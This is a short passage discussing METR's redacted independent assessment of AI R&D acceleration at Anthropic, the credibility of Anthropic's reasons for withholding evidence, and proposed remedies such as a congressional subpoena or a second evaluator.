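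Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, and said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they cannot look for defeaters in evidence they have not seen. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

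Anthropic's reason is credible, since a description of how to speed up AI research would help its rivals. But it is also convenient for a company to decide which evidence about its own risks the public may see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A less drastic remedy would be to give a second evaluator the same access and compare the estimates the two teams make independently.
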